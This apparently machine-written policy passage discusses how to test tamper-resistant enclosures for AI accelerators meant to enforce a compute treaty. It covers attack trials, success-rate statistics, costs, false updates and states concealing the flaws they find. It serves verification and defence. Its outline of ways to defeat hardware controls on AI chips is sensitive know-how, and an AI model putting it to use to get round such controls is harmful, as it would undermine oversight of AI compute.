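Researchers could test such hardware by attacking a prototype. They would need perhaps a hundred complete enclosures with working accelerators inside, all the design documents, and at least a year. They would try to extract a key, or use the accelerator without restrictions, before the device responded.

Whether an attacker could open one device would matter less than how many it would destroy in opening more. If the team practised on spare devices, then attacked 100 new ones and failed every time, the true success rate could still, statistically, be almost 3 per cent. At that rate, a prover would have to attack about 3,300 accelerators to free 100, and would destroy the other 3,200. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the 3,300 accelerators would cost about $100 million. A state could afford that, but it could hardly hide the loss of 3,200 registered chips,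 so an enclosure could be good enough for a treaty without being unbreakable.

This reasoning fails if the attack becomes routine. A team that needed six months to open the first device might open each of the next fifty in a day, with no failures. Then the enclosure would only delay the prover, and the states would need guards around it. The team should therefore continue the test after the first break-in, repeating its method on new devices until it can reliably estimate the success rate and the cost of each break-in.

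Other tests could check the rest of the design. A second group could run several hundred enclosures at full load for a year, through heat, vibration and power cuts, and count the false alarms. A third could order a batch of the secure processors with a few secretly altered, and see whether inspectors from two countries found the altered ones. A fourth could try to get a false update accepted, or to shut down the whole batch at once.

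A successful attack would be more conclusive than a failed one, because an intelligence agency might succeed where a university or commercial team had failed. Each state could have its own laboratories attack the devices before it signed the treaty. But a laboratory that found a vulnerability would give its government a way to cheat as well as a reason to distrust its rival, and the government might prefer to sign and keep the vulnerability secret.
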